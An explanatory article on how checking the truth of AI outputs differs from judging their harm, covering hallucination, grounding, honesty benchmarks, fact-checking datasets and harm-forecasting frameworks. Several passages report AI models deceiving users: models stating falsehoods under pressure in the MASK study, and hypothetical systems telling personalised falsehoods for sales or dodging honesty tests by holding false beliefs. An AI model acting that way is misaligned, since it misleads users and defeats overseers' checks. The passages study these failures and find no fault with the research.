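# Checking whether AI outputs are true, and how this differs from judging their harm

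## Judging a claim's truth and judging its harm

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true. Newspapers and magazines check their own articles before printing them, and organisations such as the American site PolitiFact check what politicians say in public. Fact-checking now also extends to AI systems, which answer questions, summarise documents and write articles. Harm assessment, by contrast, means estimating how content affects, or could affect, people's beliefs, health, safety or institutions. Researchers and platforms disagree about whether to judge truth on its own, start from harm, or leave the decision to raters, who usually disagree with each other.

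### Claims and verdicts

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "the bridge opened in 1913". "When did the bridge open?" asserts nothing, and "the bridge is beautiful" expresses a taste that no evidence could settle. Nobody can settle "the bridge will close next year" until next year. Some statements are true or false, but nobody can gather the evidence to check them. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives the example "I woke up at 7 am today". The dataset *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and leaves out forecasts and personal opinions.

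Ordinary sentences can mix value judgements with factual claims. "The council's shameful budget cut library funding by 8%" contains both an insult and a number. *AFaCTA* (2024), a method for labelling factual claims, counts such a sentence as factual if it explicitly presents something a checker could verify. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) instead labels each claim within the sentence by type, such as a past or present quantity, a prediction or a personal experience.

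A checkable claim may still not be check-worthy, meaning worth the effort of checking. Guo and colleagues contrast "water is wet" with a claim about how many Americans had COVID-19 in January. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) sorts factual sentences from US presidential debates by whether the public would be interested in knowing if they are true. *AFaCTA* calls verifiability and check-worthiness "perpendicular dimensions", because verifiability depends on a sentence's content, while political and social context affects whether it is worth checking. Fact-checkers therefore make some judgement about consequences before they reach a verdict on truth. Guo and colleagues point out that this judgement varies with time and audience. In 2021 a falsehood about COVID-19 mattered more than one about the Spanish flu, and the general public may overlook falsehoods that hurt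 a marginalised group.

A verdict is the label a checker gives a claim, usually "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many automatic systems trust their evidence without checking it, so a verdict is only about how the claim relates to that evidence. "Conflicting evidence" covers sources that disagree. In *AVeriTeC* it also covers cherry-picking, where a technically true claim misleads by leaving out context. For example, a shop might advertise that its sales rose 40% in March without mentioning that they fell by two thirds in February.

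A verdict of "not enough evidence" reflects the search for evidence as much as the facts themselves. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a language model reads passages found by retrieval (searching a collection or the web for text that bears on the claim) and proposes a verdict, which a program then tests. A verdict of supported or refuted stands only if the model rated at least one passage as pointing that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a supported verdict, the model must also have marked the evidence as covering what the claim asserts. If the claim is about what somebody said, a second call to a model checks for proof of the speaker, the statement and its time. A verdict that fails any of these tests becomes "not enough information", so a true claim can be given that label because the tests are strict.

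### How fluent text can be false

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far and picks among them. It learns those likelihoods in pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through a network and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A later stage, post-training, rewards answers that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and code, answers that pass a check for correctness. The pre-training objective does not refer directly to truth. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that it encourages a model to generate plausible text, and a wrong date can look as plausible as the right one.

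A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper's explanation starts with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities across many examples, but it can't predict a stranger's birthday from their name. The paper shows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even when the data contain no errors. This result applies to models that fit their training text well, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never err. Post-training could teach models to abstain more often when their confidence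 or evidence is too weak. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Systems with web access can look up facts that were missing from their training data, but they may then repeat errors from the search results.

### Factuality, grounding and honesty

Factuality means that an output agrees with the facts. Grounding means that a particular document given to the system supports the output, whether or not the document is right. Honesty means that what the system says agrees with what it itself represents as true.

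Suppose a user gives a chatbot a leaflet about a bridge and asks when the bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1913, but the leaflet misprints the year as 1931. When asked neutrally and without the leaflet, the chatbot always answers 1915. If it now answers 1931, the answer is grounded in the leaflet, but it is false and departs from what the chatbot represents as true. If it answers 1913, perhaps because the user hinted at that year, the answer is factual but neither grounded nor honest. If it answers 1915, the answer is honest but false, and the leaflet doesn't support it. The answer "The leaflet gives 1931" is grounded and true, and it doesn't conflict with the chatbot's usual answer, because it is a claim about the leaflet rather than the bridge.

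Testing grounding, honesty and accuracy requires a different comparison for each. Jacovi and colleagues test grounding with 1,719 prompts, each of which includes a document, and fail an answer if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt. Repeating a misprint from the document would not count against the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by pressuring a model to state something false, for instance in a press statement, then asking it about the same proposition several times in neutral terms and comparing the answers. It also compares the neutral answers with the facts to measure accuracy. Across 27 models up to early 2025, more computing power in training correlated with more correct neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) and with less honesty (−0.60). Consistent neutral answers are only a proxy for what a model represents as true,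 but the gap between the two correlations is wide enough to show that a better-informed model is not necessarily more honest.

### Four combinations of truth and harm

Truth and harm can combine in four ways, and everyday cases of each are easy to invent.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A chatbot gives the correct opening hours of a library. | Someone posts a woman's correct home address in a forum whose members are harassing her. |
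| **False** | A chatbot tells a tourist that a tower is 92 metres tall when it is 97. | A chatbot tells a forager that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. |

A person can check the tower's height by consulting a survey or measuring the tower, no matter who asked. To find out whether the wrong figure does harm, they have to learn about the readers, since a mistake that doesn't affect a tourist could matter a great deal to a crane operator working next door. The same is true of the home address, even though that claim is correct. The verdict "supported" holds in every setting, but the harm depends on whether the readers are a delivery company or a crowd of harassers, which a land register doesn't record. Sources about the world settle whether a claim is true, but its harm depends on who saw it, whether they believed it and what they did next, which can be established only by observing people.

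In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) use separate evidence for truth and harm to study false claims on Reddit during hurricanes and wildfires. They assess each claim separately because the posts with false information in their hurricane data contained 1.75 false claims on average. An AI agent first compares each claim with government reports, fact-checking sites and established news. People then rate a sample of the false claims for how believable they are and how much harm they would cause if believed. The false claim that hurricanes get their names at random is unlikely to convince many people or disrupt a rescue, but the false claim that survivors must repay $750 of US federal disaster aid could keep them from applying for it.

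When people rate a claim's harm from reading it, they are predicting its effects, and their ratings depend heavily on how the scale defines harm. For the dataset *DariMis*, Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, an official language of Afghanistan, for truth and for harm. Annotators rated 919 of the 2,082 misinformation videos as low harm. They rated 16 of the 1,607 true videos as medium harm and none as high. But the guidelines define medium harm as potential for moderate harm "if believed", so the scale is poorly suited to true information that can do harm, such as someone's correct home address.

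Measuring how AI outputs affect people takes a different kind of study from checking claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports both how far conversations with AI moved participants' political views and how many of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, views moved by an estimated 15.9 percentage points and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16.0% in the average condition. But one change of prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points with no significant gain in persuasion. The results fit equally well with inaccuracy being a cause of persuasion or a by-product of it. A change of opinion is also not in itself a harm. For similar reasons, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) calls for three evaluations of misinformation: whether a system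 tends to produce false output, how people interact with that output, and what happens on a larger scale, for example to trust in shared media.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

*Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, introduced the field's best-known vocabulary, which already had separate axes for falsity and harm. Misinformation is false content shared without intent to harm. Disinformation is false content shared in order to do harm. Malinformation is genuine content shared in order to do harm, such as the home address in the harassers' forum. The scheme spread widely, but in *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (2023) Wardle rejected it as too tidy.

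However, the harm axis is based on intention, which is a poor guide to effect. A forager who sincerely recommends a poisonous mushroom spreads misinformation that may kill someone, whereas a malicious rumour counts as disinformation even if nobody believes it and it hurts no one.

Many researchers no longer include intention in the definition of "misinformation". *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023) asked 150 academic experts to choose a definition; 43% chose "false and misleading information", and 30% chose the same words with "spread unintentionally" added. The broader definition, which applies regardless of intention, suits AI output better because a chatbot's intentions are hard to establish, but it also covers a wide range of content. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) warn in *Misinformed about misinformation* that the choice of definition can change a study's findings.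 A study that counts only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites finds that the average user sees very little misinformation, while one that counts hyperpartisan content finds much larger effects.

### Scoring a checker

Researchers score an automatic checker by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts people gave to the same claims. People do not always agree on these labels. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims, 100 of which have the reference label "refuted".

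| | Checker's verdict: refuted | Checker's verdict: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: refuted** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Reference label: supported** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, here (60 + 880) / 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of the checker's "refuted" verdicts that are right: 60 / 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the refuted claims that the checker caught: 60 / 100, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number,

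F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 67% here. F1 is low whenever either of its parts is low. With several labels, researchers often compute an F1 for each and take the plain average, macro-F1, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Accuracy can overstate how well a checker works when most claims have the same label. If 900 of 1,000 claims are supported, a program that marked every claim "supported" would score 90% but catch none of the other 100. In *AVeriTeC*, 62% of the test claims are refuted, because journalists tend to choose false or misleading claims to check, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 62%. Jacovi and colleagues found this problem when they compared prompts for getting language models to judge grounding. With one prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human labels on 83.7% of answers but passed 98.4% of the ungrounded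 ones, and its F1 for detecting ungrounded answers was 2.9%.

Raising a classifier's recall often lowers its precision. Baktash and colleagues trained a classifier on video titles and descriptions, first merged into one text and then as two separate inputs. Separating the inputs raised recall on misinformation from 60.1% to 67.1% but lowered precision from 78.3% to 71.4% and overall accuracy from 77.5% to 76.6%. They prefer the version with higher recall because a missed falsehood spreads unchecked, while a false alarm only sends a video to a human reviewer. That preference depends on an estimate of harm, which cannot be derived from the truth labels.

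## The case for judging truth separately from harm

Most researchers who want to judge truth separately from harm agree that falsehoods do damage, and many study fact-checking to limit that damage. They hold that a checker should decide whether a claim is true by comparing it with evidence, without considering its likely effects.

### Fact-checking as a task for machines

In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) gave computer scientists an early definition of fact checking as "the assignment of a truth value to a claim made in a particular context". Context means facts such as who spoke and when, since "unemployment is falling" may be true of one country and false of another. The definition doesn't mention the claim's audience or consequences.

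In a 2014 paper, Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel examined 221 statements that journalists at PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had already checked, and kept only 106. They dropped claims about the future, claims about causes (such as whether a law had changed a statistic) and claims that the journalists had settled with private communications or other material that wasn't online. They also dropped the claim that New Labour had "delivered a collapse in social mobility", because there is no universal definition of social mobility. Anyone with an internet connection could in principle repeat the checks on the remaining statements.

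Repeating a check doesn't always give a plain "true" or "false", so Vlachos and Riedel used a five-point scale. In 2013 George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said that real household disposable income was rising. It had grown in the latest recorded quarter but fallen by 0.1% over the latest two. It was lower over the latest four quarters than over the four before, but higher in 2012 than in 2011. Channel 4's verdict amounted to "half true". Someone who disagrees with that verdict can look up the same figures and say which period they would have used.

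Vlachos and Riedel proposed splitting the work into four steps: extract the statements to check, turn each into questions, get answers from relevant sources, and use the answers to reach a verdict. For Osborne's claim, one question would be "rising since when?" Later researchers mostly divide the work into choosing claims, finding evidence, giving a verdict and explaining it. Vlachos and Riedel already thought that users would trust a verdict only if an analysis came with it, but they left the analysis out of the scored task because it is hard to define exactly what a correct one would be. In a later talk, *Fact Checking as a Conversation*, Vlachos (2022) argued that a justification is needed because a system can't convince anybody without one and because people need to be able to check whether the verdict is correct.

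### Why keep harm out of the verdict

The first advantage of judging truth separately from harm is that a sceptic can repeat the check. A forecast of harm is harder to repeat, because harm depends on who reads the claim. A checker who judged a claim by its effects might need one verdict for a doctor and another for a frightened patient.

A truth test also applies equally to political opponents. Among Vlachos and Riedel's examples, PolitiFact rated a Republican congressman's claim about the history of Crimea "true". It rated President Obama's claim that business leaders now preferred to invest in America rather than China "mostly true", because one survey supported it but other rankings were less favourable. PolitiFact could reach both verdicts without deciding whether the country would be better off if voters believed the claims. A checker who judged by harm would have to decide that, and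 the parties often disagree about the answer. A checker can still apply a truth test unfairly, but the losing side can then point to the evidence that the checker ignored.

Finally, people often need to know whether a claim is false before they can tell what effect spreading it would have. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a post about a possible cure for COVID-19. A platform may want to put a warning on the post or remove it if the cure doesn't work, but promote it if it does. However, researchers can measure whether a post caused panic without knowing if it was true. They still need to know whether it was true to say that a falsehood caused the panic, and to decide whether a correction would help.

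### A truthfulness standard for AI

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply this reasoning to what AI systems say. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, made so many mistakes that most people knew not to trust it. Evans and colleagues were more worried about later systems that could pick whichever statements best served a goal, such as making a sale, and tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people.

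One argument against a standard that prohibits only damaging falsehoods is that it would be too hard to enforce. An investigator would have to trace events well beyond the statement, and would miss people who were harmed indirectly or never found out that they had been deceived. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that an insurance policy covers floods when it doesn't. Anyone can read the policy that day and show that the claim is false. The damage may not appear until the house floods ten years later, and a customer whose house never floods may never learn that they paid for cover they didn't have.

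Evans and colleagues also decided against relying on honesty alone. They define three properties, which apply to every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system must be truthful if it has no false beliefs, but if it has them, it can mislead everyone it talks to. If training rewards a system for honesty and also for telling customers that an insurance policy covers floods when it doesn't, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the false claim. Beliefs are also difficult to inspect, and a developer could avoid an honesty test by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. A truthfulness test needs only the statement and the facts. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything would pass tests for honesty, truthfulness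 and the absence of false beliefs, so developers also have to reward useful answers.

Since nobody knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Negligence depends on what information the system had, how well AI of the time could understand the subject, and what standards of evidence apply. It doesn't depend on why the system made the statement. If the chatbot relied on an outside source it had good reason to trust, nobody was negligent. If the insurer gave it a misleading summary of the policy, the insurer could be responsible.

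On disputed questions, the standard limits how confidently a system may state a claim. A flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent, while a tentative version that mentions the disagreement would pass. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues allow this partly because the evaluators can be wrong. They also warn that political interests could take control of the evaluating body and use it for censorship or propaganda, so they want evaluators to revisit old judgements and, in at least some cases, to publish detailed reasons.

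The standard has a gap because a system can mislead people without saying anything false. The main proposed remedy is for users to ask follow-up questions, such as whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. The system would then have to reveal that it had left something out, tell a more obvious falsehood, or refuse to answer, which would look suspicious. But this helps only users who think to ask, and people who have been misled may have no reason to ask.

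Harm is also relevant to how strict the standard should be. Evans and colleagues expect that users may want a stricter standard for legal information than for television recommendations, and they accept that later standards might consider whether a falsehood caused harm. But under their proposal, an evaluator can show that a statement violated the standard without showing that it harmed anyone.

### Separate questions about the same posts

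In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), Alam, Shaar and colleagues asked annotators about falsity and harm separately. The annotators answered up to seven questions about each of about 16,000 tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch and English. The first five questions came from conversations with journalists and fact-checkers, and the last two from conversations with a ministry of public health. Annotators answered questions 2 to 5 only if the tweet contained a verifiable factual claim. The table gives the English results, with the finer answers merged into yes and no.

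| Question | Yes | No | Not sure | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim? | 2,891 | 1,651 | – | 0.75 |
| 2. Does it appear to contain false information? | 184 | 2,494 | 213 | 0.67 |
| 3. Will it affect or interest the general public? | 2,778 | 105 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 4. Does it appear harmful to society, people, companies or products? | 637 | 2,233 | 21 | 0.66 |
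| 5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 620 | 2,271 | – | 0.70 |
| 6. Is it harmful to society, and why? | 405 | 4,135 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 7. Should it get a government entity's attention? | 644 | 3,892 | 6 | 0.69 |

Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Three people labelled each tweet independently, and a discussion with outside consolidators then settled their disagreements. The figures compare each person's answers with the settled answers, which that person helped to determine, so they are probably higher than the agreement between the three people would be. In a pilot with 504 English tweets, Alam and colleagues found agreement of only about 0.4 to 0.5 on most of the subjective questions.

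Annotators often judged tweets harmful without judging them false. They labelled 637 tweets harmful and 184 false, so at least 453 of the harmful tweets were not labelled false. Even if every tweet marked "not sure" for falsity was also harmful, annotators judged at least 240 tweets both harmful and free of false information. We can't tell from these totals how many of the 184 false tweets were harmless.

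One of the tweets said that Boris Johnson had reportedly closed Britain's bars and restaurants only after France threatened to shut the border, and that this failure of leadership was costing lives. The annotators settled on the labels "probably contains no false info", "definitely harmful" and "very urgent" to check. Another tweet described an antiviral throat spray from Shanghai. The annotators were unsure whether it was false and considered it definitely not harmful, but still wanted it fact-checked very urgently. The first tweet supports the political argument for separation, because a platform that removed posts on the harm label alone would have removed a probably accurate criticism of a government.

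The agreement figures give the position less support, because annotators agreed about as well on truth (question 2, kappa 0.67) as on harm (question 4, kappa 0.66). This is a weak test, since question 2 asked only whether a tweet *appeared* false and the annotators did not investigate the claims. But it suggests that people's first impressions of truth are no more consistent than their impressions of harm, and that any advantage has to come from checking claims against evidence.

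Question 5 deliberately combines the others. The guidelines told annotators to consider likely falsity, public interest and harm when deciding whether a claim needed checking, and to reserve "very urgent" for tweets that could cause immediate harm to many people. Alam and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the detailed answers to questions 2 to 5. Training it on all four questions together raised its score on question 5 from 62.0 to 76.8 and on harm from 56.0 to 67.9, but lowered its score on public interest from 82.5 to 71.6. These are F1 scores averaged across the labels, with more weight for common ones. A single model can therefore predict a separate label for each question while using the connections between them.

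### The tasks of the CheckThat! lab

The CheckThat! lab, a recurring competition for fact-checking software, divides the work in a similar way. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a system first judges a claim's check-worthiness, then looks for earlier fact-checks of similar claims, and then gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. The last step, added in 2026, is to write an article explaining the verdict. The lab aims to combat disinformation and manipulation, but its 2024 edition listed persuasion and check-worthiness as separate topics.

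In one of the 2026 competition's three tasks, a system has to find the scientific paper that a social media post mentions without linking to it. Another task covers claims about numbers and dates. For each claim, teams receive evidence and 20 chains of reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated. Their systems must rank the chains by how useful they are for reaching the correct verdict, then give a verdict based on the best ones. The organisers score both the rankings and the verdicts.

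The article-writing task takes the separation furthest, because the organisers supply the claim, the verdict and the evidence. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, explains that an article should introduce the claim, discuss the evidence and end with a conclusion that matches the assigned verdict. The main score depends on whether the text agrees with an expert's article, whether the cited documents support what the system attributes to them, and how much of the supplied evidence it cites correctly. A secondary score measures the quality of the writing, and neither score measures what readers believe afterwards. Giving every team the same verdict allows a fair comparison of their writing, but a system could score well while arguing for a wrong verdict.

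### Choosing which claims to check

The hardest problem for this position is choosing which claims to check. Nobody can check them all, so someone has to judge which are important, as professional fact-checkers do when they rank claims by potential harm. That choice can favour one side even if every verdict is correct. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable claims during a campaign, and 100 of each party's claims are false. If fact-checkers consider party A more dangerous, they might check 400 of its claims and only 100 of party B's. If 10% of each sample is false, they would refute 40 claims by party A and 10 by party B. All 50 refutations would be correct, but a reader who counted them would conclude that party A says false things four times as often.

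Researchers have also often neglected what happens after the verdict. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and recorded who was supposed to use each tool, how, and for what purpose. Limiting misinformation was by far the most common goal, but 56% of the papers described the intended use vaguely. In 31%, a system would identify possible misinformation, but the paper did not explain whether anyone would then remove, label or investigate it. Another 19%, including a 2018 paper that Vlachos co-wrote, presented fact-checking as a way to fight misinformation without explaining how anyone would use it. Even among the clearly described uses, only 51% mentioned the intended users.

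A correct verdict can have good or bad effects depending on what people do with it. Half of the proposals for automated content moderation involved removing items that the software classified as false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider this likely to fail, since removing a message can increase its spread on other platforms or make people more curious about it. They also note that professional fact-checkers are sceptical of tools that only give them a truth score. Among papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of a fact-checker's work. The study covers only what authors wrote in introductions and abstracts, so some may have had clearer plans than they described. It still shows that researchers in a field can define truth carefully but barely examine how a verdict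 would reduce harm.

Defenders of separation can reply that a judgement of importance decides whether a claim gets a verdict, but doesn't have to affect what the verdict is. A hospital may treat the sickest patients first without letting urgency change the result of a blood test. Research on fact-checking tools can make the same distinction. For example, the annotation guidelines in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (2025) separate tools that detect possibly false statements from tools that prioritise claims by urgency or relevance. An organisation could have different people select claims and judge them, and publish its selection rules. It could also check a random sample of each party's claims, which would correct the misleading count in the campaign example.

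This reply works for selection, but it is less convincing when it comes to how much evidence a verdict requires. A checker who is 95% sure of a claim still has to decide whether that is enough to call it "supported". A mistake about whether a mushroom is edible could kill someone, so it is reasonable to demand more certainty there than for the height of a tower, where a mistake usually does little harm. A checker can keep harm out of the estimate by reporting the 95% and letting the people who will act on it decide whether it is high enough. But a checker who has to choose a single label must also choose a cut-off, which involves judging which mistakes are worse.

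## The case for starting from harm

Some researchers want fact-checkers to consider harm before they look up any evidence. They accept that whether a claim is true doesn't depend on its effects. But they think most false claims do little beyond giving some people a wrong belief, and that fact-checkers who only sort claims into true and false can't pick out the ones that get people hurt.

### Too many claims to check

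In July 2025 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact scanned public debate with AI tools and found an average of 240,437 items a day that it, or another organisation using its tools, could have checked. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (2025), by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of Africa Check, and Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, describes how Full Fact narrows these down. The software discards more than 99% as opinions, predictions, repeated claims or claims too abstract to have much impact. Fact-checkers then choose from the several dozen that remain. Full Fact writes at most ten full fact-checks a day, or about one for every 24,000 items.

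Fact-checking capacity is also shrinking. In its *2026 census*, the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 10 fact-checking projects that opened in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 89.1% of 137 organisations cited funding as a challenge.

Fact-checkers already try to choose claims by their potential harm. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield surveyed 70 organisations, and 93% said they consider whether a claim could cause specific harm now or soon, while only 26% said they consider which political side it comes from. But Cunliffe-Jones argues that most people, including fact-checkers, overestimate how many false claims could have serious consequences. If so, some of those ten daily checks go to claims that would have done no harm. Research has a similar gap, and Southwell, Brennen and Paquin have called for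 more work connecting measurements of misinformation with measurements of its effects.

### Three questions about a false claim

Cunliffe-Jones built a model for forecasting harm by studying 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. He compared the claims that contributed to harm with similar ones that didn't. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, defines harm as an injury to somebody's interests that others can verify, such as illness, violence, a distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief or a passing emotion isn't enough. A fact-checker using the model asks three questions in order:

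1. If people believed the claim, would they have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people think it is true to cause a specific harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the capacity and motivation to act, either now or after more repetition?

The fact-checker also needs research showing that claims of this kind have caused the same harm before. This requirement guards against far-fetched forecasts, but it makes fact-checkers who use the model slow to recognise a new kind of harm.

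Some errors don't affect what people understand. A news report may name the wrong type of plane in a crash and still give readers an accurate idea of what happened, why, and how many people died. Cunliffe-Jones calls such a report "narrowly inaccurate", and the fact-checker records no potential for harm. A report that a healthy person has died is substantively false. Correct statements are also substantively false if someone distorts them or takes them out of context in a way that leads people to a false conclusion. Cunliffe-Jones assumes that every substantively false claim adds slightly to people's distrust of information, and that wrongly calling an accurate claim false does the same.

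Some harms require more believers than others. In 2016 many thousands of Americans believed that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, and one of them attacked it. A damaging boycott or a changed election result takes thousands of believers. Fact-checkers look at how people respond to a claim for evidence that they believe it. If they find none, they consider whether the claim is plausible, easy to understand, emotionally powerful, consistent with a familiar story, and from a source its audience trusts.

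Yao and colleagues studied the false claim that hurricane survivors must repay $750 of US federal disaster aid. People who believe it mistake a grant for a loan, which is a substantive error. The claim can do harm even if only one household believes it and misses out on aid. A fact-checker could look for replies from survivors who say they won't apply. Survivors who qualify for aid can act on the belief by doing nothing, and fear of debt gives them a reason to. If research showed that similar rumours had put people off claiming aid, the fact-checker would conclude that the claim could seriously harm survivors. Readers in a state with no hurricane have nothing to apply for, but the same belief could hurt them after a later storm.

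A false claim can do harm without convincing anyone. Cunliffe-Jones found cases in which false claims damaged the mental health of people who had lived through trauma, clickbait spread computer viruses, and officials used false numbers in bureaucratic procedures. Someone who clicks on a headline without believing it can still get the virus. Fact-checkers using the model therefore look for such cases before they estimate how many people believe a claim.

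### How far the model has been tested

Africa Check, Full Fact and the news agency AFP's fact-checking service tried the model for six months in 2024. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, a 2025 account from CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute, describes the two tools they used. Before a fact-check, seven questions helped staff decide whether a claim could do harm if it turned out to be false. After the fact-check, staff used 14 questions to make a fuller forecast of the harm. They therefore considered harm when choosing claims and when making the later forecast, but they based the verdict on evidence.

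Participants examined 100 false claims with the second tool. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial and found that the first tool helped staff notice harmful scenarios they had missed and quickly drop unimportant claims. They also warned that different people and organisations would find it hard to apply the model accurately and consistently.

That warning matters because the model began with one person's judgements. Cunliffe-Jones (2024) coded the 250 examples in *Database for Fake News* in 30 main categories and accepts sole responsibility for any inconsistencies. His main sources were published fact-checks, which journalists write mainly to establish whether a claim is true. All the examples circulated in Africa, and fact-checkers had already considered each one worth checking, so they may not represent false claims in general.

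Cunliffe-Jones says researchers still need to test whether different users reach the same answers, and independent researchers need to compare the forecasts with what happens. The second test is difficult because a good forecast can prevent the harm it predicts. If a fact-checker flags the $750 rumour and a correction persuades survivors to apply, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by also making forecasts for claims that nobody has time to check. The Wisconsin researchers recommend keeping records of claims judged harmless too, which would show how often the model misses a harmful one.

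The model's use is spreading before anyone has done these tests. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, Full Fact's software for scoring harm applies the model at scale, and more than 40 organisations in over 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools. In 2026 researchers are using the model in a study of AI-generated misinformation for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model suits AI-generated posts because researchers can see how other people reply to and share them. When a chatbot gives a false answer in a private conversation, there are no public replies or shares to study, so researchers would have to ask users what they believed and did.

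### Judging urgency

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they choose claims. All gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm, such as rumours that provoke mob attacks or discourage vaccination. But few had a systematic method, and many decided by talking to colleagues. They also faced other pressures. Some worked for organisations that social media platforms paid by the number of fact-checks, and many postponed claims that would take too long to check. Some avoided claims with little reach because a fact-check would publicise them further.

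Sehat and colleagues turned these interviews, earlier research and workshops into a questionnaire called FABLE, after the initials of its five dimensions.

| Dimension | What makes a false claim more urgent | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | It damages trust within a society over time. | Does the message attack the election process? |
| Actionability | It prompts people to do something directly harmful. | Does it include a call to action or someone's address? |
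| Believability | A particular community is likely to believe it. | Is good information refuting it hard to find? |
| Likelihood of spread | It is likely to reach many people and places. | Do the people sharing it have large followings? |
| Exploitativeness | It takes advantage of people's weaknesses. | Does it frighten people or target children? |

FABLE assesses a post on several dimensions without combining them into a total score. Sehat and colleagues compare a post claiming that COVID-19 vaccines stop women getting pregnant with a candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Neither calls for action, and both could spread widely. The vaccine post may be more believable, while the accusation raises more concern about fragmentation. An organisation still has to decide whether a threat to many people's health matters more than damage to one person's reputation and an election.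 One fact-checker who reviewed the questionnaire warned against adding up the dimensions, since a total would hide that choice.

Many of FABLE's questions would also get a "yes" for a true message. An accurate flood warning frightens people and calls for action, and an accurate report of bribery in a ministry reduces trust in a public institution. Sehat and colleagues accept that some distrust is healthy and intend FABLE for inaccurate or misleading messages, so someone still has to judge whether a message is true. FABLE also builds on fact-checkers' own sense of what is urgent, and Cunliffe-Jones considers that sense unreliable. Only four fact-checkers reviewed the near-final version, and Sehat and colleagues say that this validation "is not robust".

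Full Fact's *Framework for Information Incidents* grades the severity of information incidents, which are clusters or surges of false or misleading claims about an event or topic. Its five levels range from everyday misinformation at level 1 to a rare crisis at level 5. Fact-checkers, platforms and others choose a level together by considering how far the claims have spread, whether people are changing their behaviour, what harm could result and how much work the incident creates. In April 2019, rumours in Britain that 5G phone signals killed birds were at level 2 because they stayed within small communities. In early 2020 they merged with rumours about the coronavirus and people vandalised phone masts, which Full Fact would have classed as level 3. It puts only the start of the COVID-19 pandemic at level 5.

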